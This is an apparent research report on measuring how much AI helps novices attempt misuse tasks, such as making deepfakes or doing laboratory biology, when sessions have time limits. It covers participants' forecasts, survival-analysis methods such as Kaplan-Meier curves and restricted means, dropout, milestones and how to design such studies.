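If a job needs another 60 minutes without AI, a programmer with the average forecast would expect to finish it in about 46 minutes with AI but, with the average result, would need about 71. That 25-minute error matters much more if the extension lasts an hour than if the programmer has all weekend.

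The programmers' belief after the trial is the most relevant part of the result, because the deepfake participants were also judging work they had just done. Hours of experience had hardly corrected the programmers' view of how AI affected their speed. One said he had "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid the changes and wrote the code himself. A deepfake participant might also waste the second hour of a session and remember it as steady progress.

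The programmers still had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

The programmers in the trial were experts, with an average of five years' experience on their projects. They were predicting how fast they would work on jobs they could do, whereas a novice who runs out of time in a deepfake session is predicting whether they can do the job at all. Becker and colleagues also caution that AI may well speed up people working on unfamiliar code, which is closer to a novice's position. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not hold for newer ones.

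Two 2026 papers found a similar error among members of the public. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,691 people in total, on small tasks such as adding two numbers, correcting a sentence or summarising a text. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with a chatbot.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
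|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With a chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by the chatbot | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

On average, people estimated fairly accurately how long the jobs would take them alone, but with a chatbot the jobs took twice as long as they expected. They spent much of the time writing the request. On the easiest versions of the jobs, using the chatbot made people ten seconds slower.

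Using a chatbot made the misjudgement worse. In another of the experiments, Yu and colleagues had some people do two jobs with a chatbot and others do them alone. Those who had used the chatbot were afterwards more inclined to believe that it saved time, and chose it for 44.5 per cent of later jobs, compared with 27.7 per cent among the others. A participant who has spent two hours with a chatbot may therefore be overconfident about what a third hour would achieve.

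The same team reports a similar experiment with 1,237 people in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Jobs took almost a minute longer with AI than people had predicted, while predictions for working alone were again accurate on average. Some errors cancelled out in that average, since people underestimated their unaided time by about 29 seconds on information-processing jobs and overestimated it by about 24 seconds on writing jobs.

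In both papers, one group made the predictions and another did the work, because predicting a task first would have made people familiar with it. The results therefore show that the public is wrong on average, but they don't show how often an individual is wrong. The smaller experiment excluded incorrect and careless answers before comparing times, so it measured how long successful attempts take and didn't measure how likely people are to succeed.

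These jobs took seconds or minutes, so the results apply best to participants with one short, familiar step left. If that step is trimming a clip in software they have used before, their estimate may be about right. If they plan to have a chatbot fix the problem in five minutes, doubling the estimate would be reasonable, though neither paper tested anything as long or as unfamiliar as making a deepfake.

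### Confidence in an answer

The studies of timing provide little evidence on whether a finished product would be good enough. The best evidence comes from Zhang, whose participants rated their confidence from 1 to 100 with each interim answer to a biology problem. Even answers given with 100 per cent confidence scored on average about 0.45 with AI and 0.35 without it, where 1 is a perfect score.

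Participants with AI were more confident than the control group at every checkpoint, and their confidence was closer to their actual scores. When they were more than 40 per cent confident, they consistently scored higher than equally confident control participants. Giving every confident participant the same weight would therefore overrate the control group and make the uplift look too small.

People are probably better at judging whether they have made a deepfake than whether they have solved a virology problem. One reason is that they can easily tell if they have no video, but may not notice that an answer is wrong. Another is that three of the eight sets of biology problems required participants to pick out every correct statement from a list, which is harder than getting most of them right. The difference is smaller if the deepfake has to be convincing, because its maker has watched it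 too often to see it as a stranger would.

Zhang's participants were also rating answers they had already written, whereas the deepfake participants were predicting the results of work they had not done and so had more ways to be wrong.

Zhang's rule for ending a task early only required participants to remember whether they had made progress since the previous checkpoint, which is a more reliable judgement than whether they needed more time. Researchers running a deepfake study could ask the same question every half hour. Anyone who answered "no progress" at the last two checkpoints would need a good reason to expect progress in the next hour.

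### How much the weighting changes the result

None of these studies asked people who had run out of time whether they could finish and then gave them the time, so none of them supplies the share who would be right. A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that share. Suppose that 20 of the 30 people who failed in the open-ended deepfake session say they would finish with more time, and that a share p of them are right. Suppose also that one of the other ten (10 per cent) would finish, despite not claiming so. With the nine who had already succeeded, the success rate would be

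(9 + 20p + 1) / 39.

| Share of the 20 who prove right | Claimants who finish | Total successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 28 of 39 | 72% |
| 45% | 9 | 19 of 39 | 49% |
| 20% | 4 | 14 of 39 | 36% |

The same 20 statements could mean that nearly three-quarters of these novices can make a deepfake or that only about a third can. The middle row is a reasonable case to include because it resembles Zhang's result for fully confident participants with AI and the share of students who met their own predictions. It is not an estimate, because those people were making different judgements.

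The estimated completion rate with more time also depends on how many people say they needed it. If ten people had said so instead of 20, with 45 per cent of them right and 10 per cent of the other 20 also finishing, the rate would be about 40 per cent instead of 49. Some participants may also be too modest to say they could have finished. If 20 people made the claim and 45 per cent of them were right, the rate would rise from 49 to 59 per cent if five of the ten who didn't make it would have finished, instead of one.

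Every figure in the example also needs a stated number of hours. If the 20 people meant two more hours, the result estimates F(4). If some meant an hour and others a month, the total doesn't correspond to any point on the completion curve.

### Which claims deserve more weight

Researchers who use a single value of p treat a participant with a finished voice recording the same as one who never got a program to open. They can do better by checking how much of each participant's claim rests on what that person has already done.

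A participant's claim to have needed more time is most credible when they have finished a component, can name the one step left and can explain how they would do it. The nine people who had only audio in the session with prescribed tools were close to this position. Of the 26 people in that session who made a voice, 17 completed the video within the limit, so the remaining steps were possible for novices. But the nine were slower than the 17, so their chance of finishing with a little more time may have been below the 65 per cent that these figures give.

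A component deserves less weight if it doesn't lead anywhere, like a phone-app clip with a fixed soundtrack.

Participants who were waiting for a program to finish also have good reason to say they needed more time, if the program shows its progress and they have seen it work on a shorter clip. Most of the remaining time is then computation, which they can estimate from the screen.

Participants' claims that they needed more time are harder to judge when they were still debugging at the end. Someone who fixed four errors in the last hour and was working on a fifth has a better case than someone who had been stuck on the same error message since the first half hour. Either claim is weak if the participant can't say what they would try next. A plan to switch tools deserves little weight, because the participant would be starting again with a program whose problems they haven't yet encountered.

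If a participant says they needed more time but has nothing working and no next step in mind, the claim rests on little more than hope, and researchers should give it only slightly more weight than if the participant had said nothing. They should also give the claim less weight if the participant reports having lost motivation, unless a particular obstacle caused the loss and more time would remove that obstacle.

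To continue the hypothetical example, suppose the 20 claimants consist of eight people with a finished component and a named last step, five who have a program running but no output, and seven with nothing working. If a researcher judges their chances to be 70, 30 and 10 per cent, the expected number of extra successes is

8 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.1 = 7.8.

Adding the 7.8 extra successes to the nine original ones and the one from the other ten gives 17.8 of 39, or about 46 per cent. That is close to the 49 per cent from the flat weighting. The eight people with a component account for 5.6 of the 7.8 extra successes, so a reader who doubts the total now knows which attempts to examine. The three percentages are still judgements, and researchers who use such weights should publish them and show the result for higher and lower ones.

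### Better questions to ask

"Could you have made the deepfake with more time?" is a poor question. It suggests an explanation for failure, permits only yes or no, and leaves each participant to imagine a different amount of time. The following questions, in this order, would be more informative:

- What were you doing when the time ran out?
- When did you last get something new to work, and what was it?
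- What would you do next, and what steps would remain after that?
- What is most likely to go wrong?
- Suppose you carried on with the same equipment and the same help. What is the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that you would have a complete video with sound after one more hour? After two more hours? After eight?

The early questions are factual, so researchers can check the answers against files and screen recordings. Answering them also makes the participant think about the state of the work before giving a probability. The question about what could go wrong is included because people rarely think of obstacles unprompted. It may not be enough to change their forecasts, just as recalling past work was not enough to change the students' forecasts.

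Researchers can ask participants to estimate their chance of finishing by several different times, which gives each participant's own forecast of the completion curve. The estimates should never fall as the hours increase, so someone who answers 40, 60 and 50 per cent has probably misunderstood the question. Researchers can also average the answers. If the 30 people who failed gave an average of 40 per cent for one more hour, they would be forecasting 12 more successes, for a total of 21 in 39, or 54 per cent, after three hours. That is a definite forecast, though probably too high, given the evidence on planning.

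A study can also adapt the method that removed the students' bias. Participants could estimate at the start how long each step will take. At the end, they would compare those estimates with the actual times and work out how long the remaining steps would take if they overran by as much, before giving a new forecast. Someone who expected to choose a tool in ten minutes but took an hour might then reconsider a forecast of finishing in 20 more minutes.

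Mehta and colleagues had some of the data needed to test these claims. Before the first session, they asked participants how optimistic they were about finishing the task, and each participant kept the same identification code in both sessions. The team could have checked whether optimists did better, and whether people who asked for more time in the first session succeeded in the second. The better tools in the second session would have made the results harder to interpret, but if participants' optimism was unrelated to their results, their forecasts about extra time would be unreliable.

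Researchers should ask separately whether participants would keep going, since a participant may be imagining more time with a researcher watching and a fee at the end. Asking whether they would continue that evening, alone and unpaid, comes closer to the choice a misuser faces. The answer is still only a statement of intent, and researchers can test it properly only by giving participants more time.

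Before participants estimate how likely they would have been to reach the required quality with more time, they should see one clip that meets the standard and one that narrowly fails. They should also give this estimate before anyone tells them whether their own attempt succeeded, because someone who has just learned they failed has more reason to blame the time limit.

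## Estimating ability when many attempts are unfinished

One way to guess what would have happened after the time limit is to use participants' forecasts. Another is to use data recorded during the session, such as when some participants succeeded and how far the others got.

Counting the 30 people without a complete fake as failures gives the correct F(2) for the open-ended deepfake session, but only a guess at F(4). Someone who would have finished after two hours and five minutes should count as a success at four hours, so treating every unfinished attempt as a failure can make the F(4) estimate for these 39 people too low, but never too high.

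A fixed limit is still useful for comparisons. UK AISI, which commissioned RAND's cyber trial, gives AI agents a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) when it measures how long a task they can complete. It acknowledges that the cap artificially lowers success rates, but keeps it so that it can compare models. In a separate cybersecurity experiment, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would probably still improve beyond that. A two-hour limit is similarly defensible for comparing this year's deepfake tools with last year's, even if it is a poor guide to what people could achieve with more time.

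### Kaplan-Meier curves and restricted means

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long something takes to happen when some observations end before it does. It developed around medical trials, which usually end while some patients are still alive. In a misuse study, the event of interest is a participant's success at the task.

The standard way to draw a completion curve from such data is the Kaplan-Meier method. The researcher goes through the session in order and, each time someone succeeds, works out what share of the people still under observation did so. If n₁ people are under observation just before the first success time and d₁ of them succeed then, and so on for later times, the share who have not succeeded by time t is

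S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each success time up to t. The completion curve is F(t) = 1 − S(t).

Suppose five people start a two-hour session. Ann succeeds after 30 minutes, Ben's internet connection fails after 60, Cara succeeds after 90, and the other two are still working at the end. Ann was one of five, so S, the estimated share who have not yet succeeded, falls to 4/5, or 80 per cent. Ben's departure doesn't change it. Cara was one of the three people left, so S falls to 80 × 2/3 = 53 per cent. F(2), the estimated share who succeed within two hours, is therefore 47 per cent. Counting Ben as a failure would give 40 per cent, and leaving him out would give 50. The Kaplan-Meier method includes Ben's hour without success and assumes that he would then have done about as well as the people who stayed.

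If everyone works until they succeed or the session ends, the curve at two hours equals the ordinary success rate. The curve is still worth drawing because it shows whether successes continued steadily up to the limit or stopped well before it.

Researchers often want an average time too, but they can't calculate an ordinary average when some times are missing. The restricted mean is the average time up to a chosen limit, counting anyone who has not succeeded by then as having taken the full limit. It equals the area under S(t) up to that limit. In the example, S(t) is 100 per cent for the first 30 minutes, 80 per cent for the next 60 and 53 per cent for the last 30, which gives a restricted mean of 94 minutes. The average of 16 minutes 18 seconds in the password study is a restricted mean with a limit of 30 minutes. For the open-ended deepfake session, the restricted mean must lie between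 about 1.5 and 2 hours, because the 30 people who failed count as two hours each and the nine who succeeded took between zero and two hours.

Neither the Kaplan-Meier curve nor the restricted mean shows what would have happened after the limit. The curve stops there because observation ends, and extending it as a horizontal line assumes that nobody else would ever succeed. The restricted mean depends on the limit by definition, so a longer session would usually give a larger mean even if people worked at the same speed.

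*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how these measures behave when most people don't finish. The periods differ between tasks because some tasks opened later than others.

| Task | Period covered (days) | Restricted mean, internet only | Restricted mean, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 53.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 |
| Growing cells | 53.2 | 39.3 | 33.3 |
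| Assembling DNA | 44.4 | 41.8 | 42.2 |
| Producing the virus | 39.4 | 37.0 | 35.6 |
| Measuring RNA | 23.4 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| All three core tasks | 53.0 | 51.9 | 52.0 |

The restricted mean time to finish the three core tasks is almost the whole study period in both groups, because more than nine in ten people did not finish and are counted as taking the full period. The 0.1-day difference between the groups is therefore not evidence that they would have needed about the same time to finish. The median, the time by which half the group has succeeded, is undefined for this outcome and for three of the five tasks, because fewer than half of each group succeeded.

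The results for measuring liquids depend on the test. The restricted means differ by 3.3 days, which could easily be chance (P = 0.36). In a log-rank test, which checks at each success whether the AI group has more than its share of successes, people with AI were faster (one-sided P = 0.016). The restricted mean is less sensitive here because a few people who never succeed dominate it. If the 17 people in the internet-only group who never passed had all stayed to the end, they would account for nearly 12 of the 14.5 days in that group's restricted mean.

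These are also calendar days, during which participants worked on several tasks in parallel. The researchers treat them as a rough measure of overall efficiency, not of speed on any particular task.

### Extrapolating from nine successes

To estimate anything beyond the limit, researchers have to assume a shape for the rest of the curve. The simplest assumption is a constant completion rate, which means that in every equal stretch of time the same proportion of the people still working succeed. In the open-ended session, 30/39 of the participants had not succeeded after two hours. At a constant rate, 30/39 of those would still not have succeeded after another two hours, and so on, which gives

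F(t) = 1 − (30/39)^(t/2).

At four hours this is 1 − (30/39)², or 41 per cent, and at eight hours it is 1 − (30/39)⁴, or 65 per cent. If the session were long enough, everybody would succeed.

It is more realistic to suppose that some people never would. A mixture model divides participants into those who would succeed sooner or later, a share c, and those who would not succeed however long they had. Suppose that c is 30 per cent and that the constant rate applies only to the people who can succeed. After two hours, 23.1 per cent of all participants have succeeded, which is 76.9 per cent of those who ever will. The other 23.1 per cent of the capable group are still working (the match with the success rate is a coincidence), and the same fraction of them remains after each further two hours:

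F(t) = 0.30 × (1 − 0.231^(t/2)).

The model with a 30 per cent ceiling gives a success rate of 28 per cent at four hours and 30 per cent at eight. Both models use the curve c(1 − e^(−t/a)) from the discussion of uplift, where c is the ceiling and a is the average time to succeed. Without a ceiling, a is 7.6 hours. With the 30 per cent ceiling, it is 1.4 hours, because the few people who can do the task do it quickly.

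Participants may instead spend the first hour finding and installing tools, so that nobody can finish during that hour and the constant rate starts only after it.

| Assumed curve | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, no ceiling | 12% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| Constant rate, ceiling of 30% | 16% | 23% | 28% | 30% |
| Nothing in the first hour, then constant rate, no ceiling | 0% | 23% | 54% | 84% |

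All three curves fit the published two-hour rate exactly, and so would a curve with any ceiling between 23.1 and 100 per cent, because the mixture model has two unknowns, the ceiling and the finishing rate, and there is only one data point. These models are illustrations, not estimates of what the participants would have done. The 30 per cent figure is arbitrary, and a person who completes several steps in sequence is unlikely to have the same chance of finishing in every minute.

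Individual finishing times would be of limited help. Among 39 people, the model without a ceiling predicts about five successes in the first hour, and the model with a ceiling of 30 per cent predicts about six. A few early successes would rule out the third curve, but the other two predictions are too close to tell apart from a single session. By four hours, the model without a ceiling predicts 16 successes and the model with one predicts 11, so a longer session would be much more informative than a closer analysis of a short one.

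Sampling error also grows as the extrapolation gets longer. Even if the assumption of a constant rate with no ceiling were right, the confidence interval of 13 to 38 per cent at two hours would widen to about 24 to 62 per cent at four.

A correct completion curve would also apply only to the tools that participants used. Sperisen and colleagues tested AI agents that solved each of RAND's cyber challenges in under an hour with little guidance, but people had almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours. Nobody could have predicted the agents' results by extending the participants' curves to nine or ten hours.

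### Bounds without a model

A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of possible success rates. Nine of the 39 people in the open-ended session had succeeded by the limit. Of the other 30, all or none might have succeeded eventually, so the share who would ever succeed lies between 23 and 100 per cent. The same bounds apply at four hours or at any other time after the limit.

The lower bound is less certain for similar novices outside the study, because a different sample might have produced fewer successes. Allowing for sampling error lowers it to about 13 per cent.

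The range is too wide to settle any practical question, but narrowing it requires an assumption. The earlier figure of 49 per cent (19/39) is based on the assumption that all ten people with one component would have finished and none of the 20 with neither would have. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because some of the 20 might have succeeded and some of the ten might not.

Bounds are even less useful for uplift, because unfinished attempts in the two groups can shift the estimate in opposite directions. In the biology trial, 5.2 per cent of people with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it completed the core tasks. If everyone with AI would eventually have succeeded and nobody else without it would have, the uplift would be 93 percentage points. In the opposite case, it would be −95 points. To estimate uplift beyond the time limit, researchers have to make assumptions about how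 the people still working would have done.

### People who give up

A participant who is still working when the session ends might have succeeded a few minutes later, but one who quit after 40 minutes would not have, unless something had persuaded them to start again. Statisticians call quitting a competing outcome because a person who has quit is no longer working on the task.

A common mistake is to treat people who give up like Ben, whose connection failed. Suppose that 100 people start a task. In the first hour, 20 succeed and 40 give up. In the second hour, 20 of the remaining 40 succeed, and the other 20 are still working at the limit. The share who succeeded within two hours is 40 per cent. But if a researcher enters the 40 who gave up as ordinary unfinished attempts, the Kaplan-Meier calculation is

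F(2) = 1 − (80/100) × (20/40) = 60 per cent.

The extra 20 points come from assuming that half of those who gave up would have succeeded in the second hour, as half of those who carried on did. This assumption is probably too optimistic, because people tend to give up when the task is going badly.

The 60 per cent figure estimates how many would succeed if nobody were allowed to give up, and it is right only if those who gave up had the same prospects as the others. The 40 per cent figure estimates the success rate among people who give up as readily as the participants did. It is more relevant to the impulsive student, but may still be too high because the student may lose interest sooner than a paid participant. The success rate without giving up would be more relevant to the patient fraudster, but the participants who gave up provide no direct evidence of it.

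Persistence can matter more than skill on a task that people can retry. If each attempt has a chance s of success, and a person gives up with probability q after each failure, their chance of ever succeeding is

s / (s + q(1 − s)).

The formula assumes that people don't learn from failure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, gives the example of a highly dedicated attacker who has a 1 per cent chance of giving up after each failure. With a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt, this attacker would eventually succeed in 84 per cent of cases. An equally skilled attacker with a 50 per cent chance of giving up after each failure would succeed in under 10 per cent.

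The biology trial's success rates count people who left without succeeding as failures, but its Kaplan-Meier curves treat them as unfinished, which assumes they would have done as well as the people who stayed. The published counts imply that four of the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions had grown the cells, compared with 91 of the 128 who attended regularly. Because the 25 also had less time in the laboratory, the gap doesn't show how they would have done if they had stayed, but it shows how much the curve could change if they were less capable or less interested than the rest.

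In a remote session, people can give up without leaving. About 16 of the 39 deepfake participants reported losing motivation, though some may have kept working. If all 16 failed and gave up for good, the other 23 were nine who succeeded and 14 who were still working, so at most 23 of 39 (59 per cent) would have succeeded with more time. This maximum would be higher if some of the 16 were among the nine who succeeded. A record of when each person stopped trying would have shown how many gave up.

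### Comparing only the people who finished

Aguirre and colleagues found a 2.2-fold difference in speed among novices, which was not statistically significant. The comparison includes only novices who finished, and AI may have affected which ones did.

The figure could arise even if AI made no capable person faster. Suppose there are ten novices in each group and an eight-hour limit. Without AI, two of them finish, in 5.5 hours each. With AI, two equally able people still take 5.5 hours, but four others, who would not have got started without it, finish in one hour each. The average time among finishers falls from 5.5 hours to 2.5, which is 2.2 times as fast. The benefit of AI in this example is that it triples the number of people who can do the task. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions, so something like this is possible, though few people completed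 the harder challenges at all.

The comparison can also understate the effect on speed, as in the earlier example with a three-hour limit. If people succeed at a constant rate and would take a hours on average, those who finish before a limit of L hours take an average of

a − L / (e^(L/a) − 1).

If a group would need eight hours on average to finish a task and the limit is eight hours, those who finish in time take 3.3 hours on average. If AI halves the time everyone needs, the finishers' average falls only to 2.7 hours. Comparing only finishers therefore makes AI appear to speed people up by a factor of 1.2, when the true factor is 2.

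A restricted mean avoids both problems by keeping everyone in the calculation. In the example with ten novices, it is 7.5 hours without AI and 4.7 with it, a saving of 2.8 hours per person within an eight-hour session. Studies should report it alongside the success rates, which would be 20 per cent without AI and 60 per cent with it.

Counting attempts only among the people who succeeded has the same fault. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 122 of the 153 participants succeeded at measuring liquids and only 26 at assembling DNA. Yet the median number of attempts needed to assemble DNA was two in both groups, while measuring liquids took eight attempts without AI and five with it. Assembling DNA looks easier by this measure because most people who found it hard never succeeded, so their attempts weren't counted.

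### What milestones add

Even when hardly anyone finishes, a study can still show where people stopped. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should measure success at several points in a task and describe how people used AI at each one, instead of using a single test of whether AI helped. They asked ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work to put a gene into harmless bacteria over three days. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1. An expert helped those who were stuck, and people who failed could try again.

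On the first attempt, four of the ten people passed every day's work. Nine passed the first day, four of those nine passed the second, and all four passed the third, so the second day was the main obstacle. AI users did better on it, with three of five passing, compared with one of four people without AI. These numbers are far too small to establish uplift, as the researchers acknowledge, but they are a reason for a larger study to focus on the second day. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, where a small amount of help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

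Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Researchers then get a result from everyone on every segment, including late ones that few people would otherwise reach. However, multiplying the segments' success rates doesn't necessarily give the success rate for the whole task. If a task has two segments, and half of the participants can do both while the other half can do neither, each segment has a 50 per cent success rate. The product is 25 per cent, but 50 per cent of participants would complete the task.

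The biology trial gave each task one official milestone, but the researchers found that these milestones came too late to separate people who had made a good start from those who had barely begun. They therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The scale for assembling DNA ran from 0 for never starting to 7 for two flawless products, and it treated requesting materials and requesting the right ones as separate steps.

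They then used an ordinal model, a statistical model for outcomes that have an order but no natural units. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For each task, the model assumes that

odds of reaching step k or beyond with AI = R × the same odds without AI,

with the same R for every step. An R above 1 means that people with AI tend to get further. Every participant contributes to the estimate of R, including those who stopped at the second step, which makes it more sensitive than a comparison of the few who finished. This is the model behind the estimated 81 to 96 per cent probability that AI helped people progress.

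The model's weak point is its assumption that AI helps equally at every step. For assembling DNA, the odds of reaching the official milestone were 1.29 times as high with AI as without it, but the odds of finishing were only 0.82 times as high. Both ratios could differ from 1 by chance, but if the reversal is real, a single R cannot show it. The model also doesn't account for time, so someone who got stuck at the third step in the second week gets the same score as someone who reached it on the last afternoon and was about to go on.

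### When early steps don't predict the last one

Milestones are useful evidence of what would happen after the time limit only if people who reach them tend to finish. Counts calculated from the biology trial's published percentages show that this tendency varies.

| Task | Internet only: reached milestone | Internet only: finished | With AI: reached milestone | With AI: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
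| Growing cells | 49 | 42 | 58 | 53 |
| Assembling DNA | 18 | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Producing the virus | 10 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| Measuring RNA | 7 | 5 | 14 | 8 |

For growing cells, the milestone was a good predictor of finishing the task. It required one successful round of growth, and most people who managed one round managed all three. The last step was much like the first, so someone who had reached the milestone when time ran out would have had a good chance of finishing.

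More AI users finished producing the virus than reached the milestone. The milestone required more than a quarter of the cells to take up a marker gene, but a participant could produce enough virus with a lower share. The researchers had also lowered the standard for finishing to a fifth of the original, after the trial but before they knew who had used AI. At least four people therefore succeeded without reaching the milestone. When people can skip a milestone, counting only those who reach it underestimates how many are on course to succeed. For the step-by-step analysis, the researchers used a threshold of 5 per cent instead of 25.

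The Los Alamos pilot had the opposite problem, because its daily checks overstated success. Seven people eventually passed all three days' work, three without AI and four with it, but one from each group then failed a chemical test of whether their bacteria had made the intended protein. The success rates were 60 per cent without AI and 80 per cent with it by the daily checks, but 40 and 60 per cent by the final test. The daily checks relied mainly on whether the bacteria grew, and bacteria can grow without making the protein. A deepfake study would have a similar problem if it scored a voice recording as progress without checking whether anyone could match lips to it.

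Assembling DNA is the hardest case to interpret. A larger share of AI users reached the milestone (28.6 per cent against 23.7), but a smaller share completed the full task (15.6 per cent against 18.4). Of the people who reached the milestone, 14 of 18 finished without AI and 12 of 22 with it. The difference could be due to chance, or to the time limit if AI helped more people reach the milestone late in the trial. But the milestone required only one product and allowed up to ten errors, while success required two products with no errors. The models often gave participants wrong sequences, so bad advice may have done more than lack of time to stop the ten AI users who reached the milestone but never finished.

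## Designing studies and reading results with the time limit in view

Researchers must decide before the study begins how long sessions will last and what to record as time runs out. Statistical methods cannot later recover information that was not recorded, such as whether a participant was still making progress when the session ended. Researchers can give everyone a short limit, give everyone a long one, or measure success at several points during the session.

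### A short limit

The best argument for a short limit is cost. Mehta and colleagues paid $35 for a two-hour session. At the same hourly rate, an eight-hour session would cost $140 a person, or $5,460 for 39 people, not counting bonuses or staff. The same money would pay 156 people for two hours each. If 36 of them succeeded, the success rate would still be 23.1 per cent, but its 95 per cent confidence interval would narrow from 13–38 per cent to 17–30 per cent.

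Short sessions are also easy to repeat from year to year, but the success rate may change for reasons other than the tools. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same group would perform differently six months later, simply because people are getting used to language models.

Participants can complete a short session in one sitting, so few drop out, and the control group has no time between sessions to use a prohibited chatbot. Two hours is also roughly as long as an impulsive student would spend on misuse. The result is much less useful for judging what a fraudster could do by working for longer.

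### A long limit

A long limit suits studies of determined misusers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They advise researchers who test people to consider the time limit carefully and, where possible, to imitate the conditions of likely attackers. If most participants still fail after a week, that is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after two hours.

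Longer studies cost more in wages and also lose participants. In the eight-week biology trial, 25 of 153 people left or missed too many sessions, and ten of the 39 deepfake participants never returned. Dropout distorts results most when one group loses more of its weaker members than the other. If control participants leave because the tasks are too hard, the stronger ones remain, which normally narrows the gap between the groups and makes the effect of AI look smaller. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives this example but concludes that the dropout inflates the apparent effect.

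A long study also gives participants more chances to break the rules, and the models can change while it runs. A practitioner planning a cybersecurity experiment told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. In a three-month study, researchers who missed such an update would be "comparing apples and oranges". If the update reaches everyone at the same point in their work, the groups can still be compared, but the result measures the effect of a changing system rather than of one model. If participants start on different dates, some will have had a different tool from others. Short sessions reduce this risk only if the team also runs them close together, and a small team may need weeks to supervise 39 participants one at a time.

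Even a long session is shorter than the time a determined misuser could spend. Another practitioner expected a complete novice to get little from AI at first, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. No deepfake study will last that long, but researchers can partly make up for the missing time by training participants before the clock starts. Most of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed favoured training or prior familiarity when a study aims to find the most that people can do with a model. Researchers should train both groups, because training only the AI group might also teach it something useful about the task itself.

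### Several limits or checkpoints

Researchers can measure more of the completion curve by randomly assigning people to different limits. This is the cleanest way to learn what a limit does, because everyone knows how long they have and works accordingly, but it takes many people. Suppose 23 per cent would succeed in two hours and 41 per cent in four, as the constant-rate model predicted for the open-ended deepfake session. Researchers would need about 100 people per limit, and up to 600 hours of their time, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance (P below 0.05). At the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI (P below 0.005), they would need about 170 per limit.

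The cheaper method is to give everyone a long session and record who has succeeded by two, four and eight hours, so that the same people supply every point on the curve. But people who know they have all day may start more slowly, so the two-hour figure may be lower than a study with a two-hour limit would find.

A short session with an extension falls in between. The table assumes 39 participants, nine of whom succeed in the first two hours.

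| Design | Most hours of participants' time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours for everyone | 78 | F(2) |
| Two hours, then two more for ten of those who fail | 98 | F(2), with a rough estimate of F(4) |
| Two hours, then two more for all 30 who fail | 138 | F(2) and F(4) |
| Eight hours for everyone, with checkpoints | 312 | The curve up to F(8), for people who know they have eight hours |

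People who test AI agents face a similar choice, but they set a computing budget instead of a time limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments in which the institute and the security firm Irregular gave agents far larger budgets than usual. For about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. The experiments covered only cybersecurity, and AISI notes that the results may not hold for all software tasks. They are even weaker evidence about people, who get tired and discouraged.

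Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, and with a very large one much of the money is spent on attempts that have little chance of succeeding, so the cost per success should be lowest somewhere in between. In the open-ended deepfake session, participants spent between 60 and 78 hours in total for nine successes, or roughly seven to nine hours per success. A pilot could show whether a longer session would lower that figure. But the time limit that gives the fewest hours per success may not match the time a fraudster would spend.

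### Planning the session

Before choosing a limit, researchers should write down whose misuse they are studying and how long that person would spend on it. The description should be specific enough to determine the limit, such as "a novice working alone for one evening, with up to four hours" rather than "a malicious user". They should also say whether they are measuring what people can do with AI now or what they could do after years of practice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that safety studies often conflate the two, and a longer session helps only a little with measuring the second.

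The pilot should use people like the eventual participants and run well past the planned time limit. Mehta and colleagues' pilot, in which half the participants were experienced team members, did not reveal that most novices would not finish in two hours. A larger pilot of suitable people helps, but it can still leave considerable uncertainty. Even if ten out of ten novices finished in time, the true success rate could be as low as 72 per cent. Researchers can learn more from a pilot by recording when each person finishes and what holds up those who do not.

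One practitioner suggested using AI agents as additional pilot participants. Agents can reveal confusing instructions or an unintended shortcut before any person's time is wasted. They are not useful for setting the time limit, because an agent may finish in minutes a step that takes a novice an hour.

During the session, software should record when each participant starts, finishes a component and completes the task, along with idle time and requests to AI systems. Someone should also note the cause of each delay as it happens, because how much another hour would help depends on whether the cause was, for example, a slow download or a misunderstood instruction.

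Checkpoints every half hour can be very short. The participant saves their files and ticks off the milestones they have reached, and a researcher scores the files later. Three five-minute checkpoints would use up 15 minutes of a two-hour session, so researchers should stop the clock during each one.

When time runs out, researchers should record whether each participant who has not succeeded is still working, has stopped, or was cut off by a technical fault. They should then ask those still working for their forecasts. Participants should not hear about an extension until after this step, because the prospect of more time could change their answers.

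### Offering extensions at random

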